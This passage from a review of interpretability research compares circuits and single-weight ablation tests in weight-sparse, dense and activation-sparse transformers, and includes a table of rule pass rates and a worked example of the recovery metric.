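They then changed the sparse model's channel for quotation type from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark. Changing a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon also had the expected effect, but it was weaker. These tests show that the dense model's activations contain directions with the expected effects, but not that the dense model normally computes or uses those directions in the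 way the sparse circuit does.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a second model by approximating a dense weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This divides the layer into units that each connect a few inputs to a few outputs. In models of up to 27 billion weights, circuits made of these units needed fewer connections than circuits made of transcoder features when both replacements preserved the original model equally well. An exact factorisation into dense matrices did not have the same advantage, so the sparse connections seem to matter. But the method is designed to keep the connection count low, so showing that its units match the model's own features still requires a test like the bracket predictions.

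### What single weights do

A mask search must start with a chosen behaviour. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead tested individual weights on ordinary text. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to describe those places with a short rule. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

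"Recovery" is the share of the damage from removing a weight that disappears when the weight is restored only where the rule applies, and "inverse" is the share that disappears when it is restored everywhere else. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 90%. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, inverse is 10%. A rule passed if recovery was at least 75%, inverse was at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. A random rule would have a recovery of about the share of text it covers, so it would not be expected to pass.

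The study compared two sparse models with two dense ones. Drori's pair had the same architecture and training data, which makes his dense model the better control:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
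| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the conference version of the study, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The last column is a better guide, because many of the dense models' apparent successes depended on which text the researchers used. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

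Some weights each covered part of a neuron's job. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and its input weights had separate rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. In the quote-closing circuit, a rule about only the current token scored −0.98 for one weight, far below the pass mark of 0.75. A rule that could also refer to the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have a clear role that the rules could not express.

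This test removes a single weight and leaves the rest of the model intact, so it cannot assemble a new circuit the way a mask search can. It also covers much more text than a single task does. But it only identifies when a weight matters, and most nonzero weights in both sparse models failed the strictest test. The low rates for dense models mean that their features rarely match single weights, though those models may still have interpretable features.

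### Sparse activations as an alternative

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, kept the weights dense and limited the activations instead. Their small language model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP, of which only eight can be active for any token. Another language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, and 50% for guessing.

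Circuits for single prompts had a median of 12 neurons. They are weaker evidence than the bracket circuit because the search used zero ablation and each circuit had to reproduce only one prediction. One circuit was checked further. It came from the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model completes with "eat", and it included a neuron for hunger. Strongly reversing that neuron's activation made "eat" and "ate" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

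The researchers also trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, so they knew which features to look for in it. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Removing one dense neuron would therefore disturb many features, even though the two MLPs compute nearly the same thing.

### The conditions behind these matches

The results from weight-sparse models fit Zhang's suggestion that training can organise a computation around sparsity. Lottery-ticket pruning falls between sparse training and pruning a finished network, since the network retrains after every round. It can develop local patches or periodic weights during this retraining, so these may be features of the ticket more than of the original network.

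Drori's misleading circuits also came from weight-sparse models, so sparse training alone does not prevent them. The bracket circuit correctly predicted the full model's behaviour on text outside the pruning data, whereas many of Drori's pronoun circuits failed that kind of test.

When the algorithm a network uses is known, researchers can check the features as well as the answers. But they have fully worked out the algorithm only for a few small tasks, such as modular addition. For most behaviours of large models, it is more practical to test the proposed circuit's predictions on new inputs. The most informative inputs are those where a plausible alternative circuit would give a different answer.
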